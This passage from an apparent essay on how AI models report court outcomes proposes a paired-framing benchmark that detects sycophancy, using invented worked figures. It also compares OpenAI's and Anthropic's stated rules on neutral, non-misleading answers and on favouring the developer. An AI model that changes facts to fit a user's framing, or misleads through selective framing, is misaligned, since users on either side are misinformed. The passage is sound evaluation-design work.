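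A first benchmark of 250 prompts would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time. The framework can confirm that a company settled, but working out how far the settlement should change anyone's view of the accusation would still require Bayesian reasoning.

### A paired-framing test

To find out whether a user's framing changes the answer, a tester has to ask about the same dispute in more than one way, for example once as someone who favours the claimant and once as someone who favours the defendant. A grader who sees only the answers would mark each one right if it gives the correct outcome, makes clear whether anyone decided the merits and accepts no false premise.

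Suppose that, over 100 disputes, a model is right on 88 under the claimant's framing, 70 under the defendant's and 65 under both. It is therefore right only under the claimant's framing in 88 − 65 = 23 disputes, and only under the defendant's in 70 − 65 = 5. The accuracy gap between the framings is 23 − 5 = 18 percentage points, but correctness changes with the framing in 23 + 5 = 28 disputes. The gap shows which side's users get worse answers. It understates how often wording matters, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

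The table compares this model with two extreme ones, on the assumption that courts ruled for claimants in half of the disputes and for defendants in the rest.

| Invented model | Right, claimant's framing | Right, defendant's framing | Right under both | Gap | Correctness changes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 88 | 70 | 65 | 18 | 28 | 79% |
| Always agrees with the user | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
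| Ignores the user's view but is usually wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

A model that always agrees with the user misleads both sides equally, so it has no gap, but counting the changes exposes the problem. The last model scores perfectly on both measures of framing, and only its accuracy shows that it is nearly useless. A tester who reported just one of these figures could make a bad model look good.

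If claimants won most of the disputes, a sycophantic model would score higher on questions framed the claimant's way because that framing was more often right. The test set should include about as many wins for each side, or the tester should report results separately for each kind of outcome. The set should also include disputes with no ruling on the merits, recent decisions that a model would have to look up, and questions whose premises are true.

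Some changes will be random. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study in which models decided who should win legal disputes. Some models answered the same question inconsistently in up to half of cases, even with the usual setting for randomness at zero. The tester should therefore also repeat each question in identical words. If correctness changes in 10 disputes when the wording stays the same, about 10 of the 28 changes may be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the split of 23 to 5, because a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 1,100 tests if changes in either direction were equally likely.

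Posner and Saran used a related design when they gave GPT-5 several versions of a car accident case, varying which party deserved more sympathy and which state's law should apply. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time, compared with 52% for the 61 federal judges in the original study, and sympathy made no difference. But GPT-5 had the full legal materials, and the sympathy came from facts about the parties. A user who asks "Why was he cleared?" applies a different kind of pressure and often supplies no documents.

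### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, comes close to requiring a model to pass this test. The December 2025 version says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It also says that where there are several perspectives, a model should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support.

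Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral wording on contested questions. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Anthropic also considers it deceptive to deliberately create a false impression through true statements or selective framing. That would rule out the supporter's answer about OpenAI if Claude wrote it to mislead.

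The two documents largely agree, but OpenAI's rule on phrasing is easier to test, and Anthropic's rule on selective framing deals more directly with answers that are true but misleading. Both depend on the model recognising which questions are contested. People disagree about whether OpenAI should be liable for the break-in, but whether a court has held it liable is a factual question, even while the parties are still fighting over the case. A model that treated the factual question as contested would give a balanced answer when the correct answer was "no".

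Neither document sets out a specific procedure for reporting court outcomes, and both describe intended rather than measured behaviour. A tester should include disputes involving the model's own developer and its rivals, because people will ask ChatGPT about California's suit against OpenAI and Claude about suits against Anthropic. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing users. Pairing disputes that involve Anthropic with similar ones that involve its rivals could test whether Claude follows this instruction.

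### Do AI summaries help readers understand rulings?

The evidence is encouraging but limited. In *Translating Legalese* (2024), Ash, Kesari and colleagues used AI to write simple summaries of court opinions and compared them with existing summaries by experts. In a survey experiment, the AI summaries helped people understand the key features of a ruling. Readers also rated them higher, especially those with less formal education.

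Posner and Saran cite another study, by Heddaya and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's summaries of Supreme Court opinions matched and sometimes surpassed experts' summaries in clarity, accuracy and style. This finding doesn't show what readers learned from the summaries.

These results may not carry over to the outcomes that people most often misread. A full Supreme Court opinion usually explains what the Court decided and why, but a voluntary dismissal may be only one line long, and the important fact is what was left undecided. A model can also make an explanation less accurate by simplifying "the judge found that the claimant lacked standing" to "the judge rejected the claim".

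A better experiment would randomly give readers either a model's usual answer or one that follows the procedure above, then ask them whether anyone had decided if the accusation was true. It should not rely on expert graders alone, because even an accurate answer can leave readers with the wrong idea. In the truck experiment, for example, many participants misremembered the outcome reported in a short article.

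### Length, jargon and evasion

A careful answer can be short. The good answer about OpenAI has 49 words, compared with 26 and 30 for the two poor ones, but it can be cut to 13: "No court has ruled on that, though OpenAI says its models did it." Answers become too long when a model adds every possible qualification to every answer. A short answer should include a qualification if the reader would probably believe something false without it. In this case it should say that nobody has ruled, but it can often leave out the name of the court.

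Answers that use phrases like "dismissed without prejudice for want of standing" can fairly be called too legalistic. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) found that people understood and remembered contract excerpts less well when the excerpts contained typical features of legal writing, such as jargon and clauses embedded in the middle of sentences. A model can instead write "the judge said they had no right to sue over this, and didn't decide whether the water was poisoned". Readers don't need legal training to understand this distinction, just as football fans know that a match abandoned because of fog hasn't shown which team was better.

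"No court has ruled" can also sound evasive, and sometimes it is. A model that gave only this answer about a fraud claim from the 2020 election would be leaving out the recounts and audits, which are strong evidence about who won. It should also say what the evidence shows. Where the evidence is weaker, the model can still say which way it leans, as when it leans against the claim that acetaminophen causes autism. On whether OpenAI broke California law, a model can explain the allegations and what OpenAI has acknowledged, but a confident verdict would be a guess about evidence that no court has yet tested.
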